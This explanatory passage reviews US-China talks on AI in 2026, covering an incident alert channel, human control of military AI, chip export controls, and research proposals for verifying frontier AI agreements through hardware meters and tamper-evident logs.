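China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Bessent proposed at the talks that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the US side kept export controls on chips out of the discussion.

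Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue. The American account, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), list the same two outcomes, and neither mentions inspection. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The channel would depend on each government's reports about itself, so it could not replace verification. Alongside an inspection agreement, it could still give the governments a place to raise an unexplained alarm before either made a public accusation.

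Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The instruments discussed here would not help much to verify it, because a power meter can't show whether an officer approved a strike. The two countries also reached an agreement in November 2024 on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*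 (2025) suggests building on it with an official dialogue about military AI.

In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, AsiaOne reports. Competition over chips could make inspection harder to negotiate, because a list of every chip in a center would show a rival how well its export controls were working. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

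Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further and drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures for this purpose. According to Harack and colleagues, existing hardware is enough to verify some possible agreements, while others need major investment first, so negotiators could begin with a modest rule.

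Some Chinese researchers also want evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research center at Tsinghua University, Dong argues that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that others besides the developer could hold them. As with other tamper-evident logs, someone independent would still have to check that the entries were true.

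The closest thing to a shared position is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published on November 24. Its twelve authors, who include Americans and Chinese, write as researchers rather than for their governments. They examine how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both trust. Joint development would matter even for a simple rack meter, because neither government is likely to accept one that the other designed and built alone.
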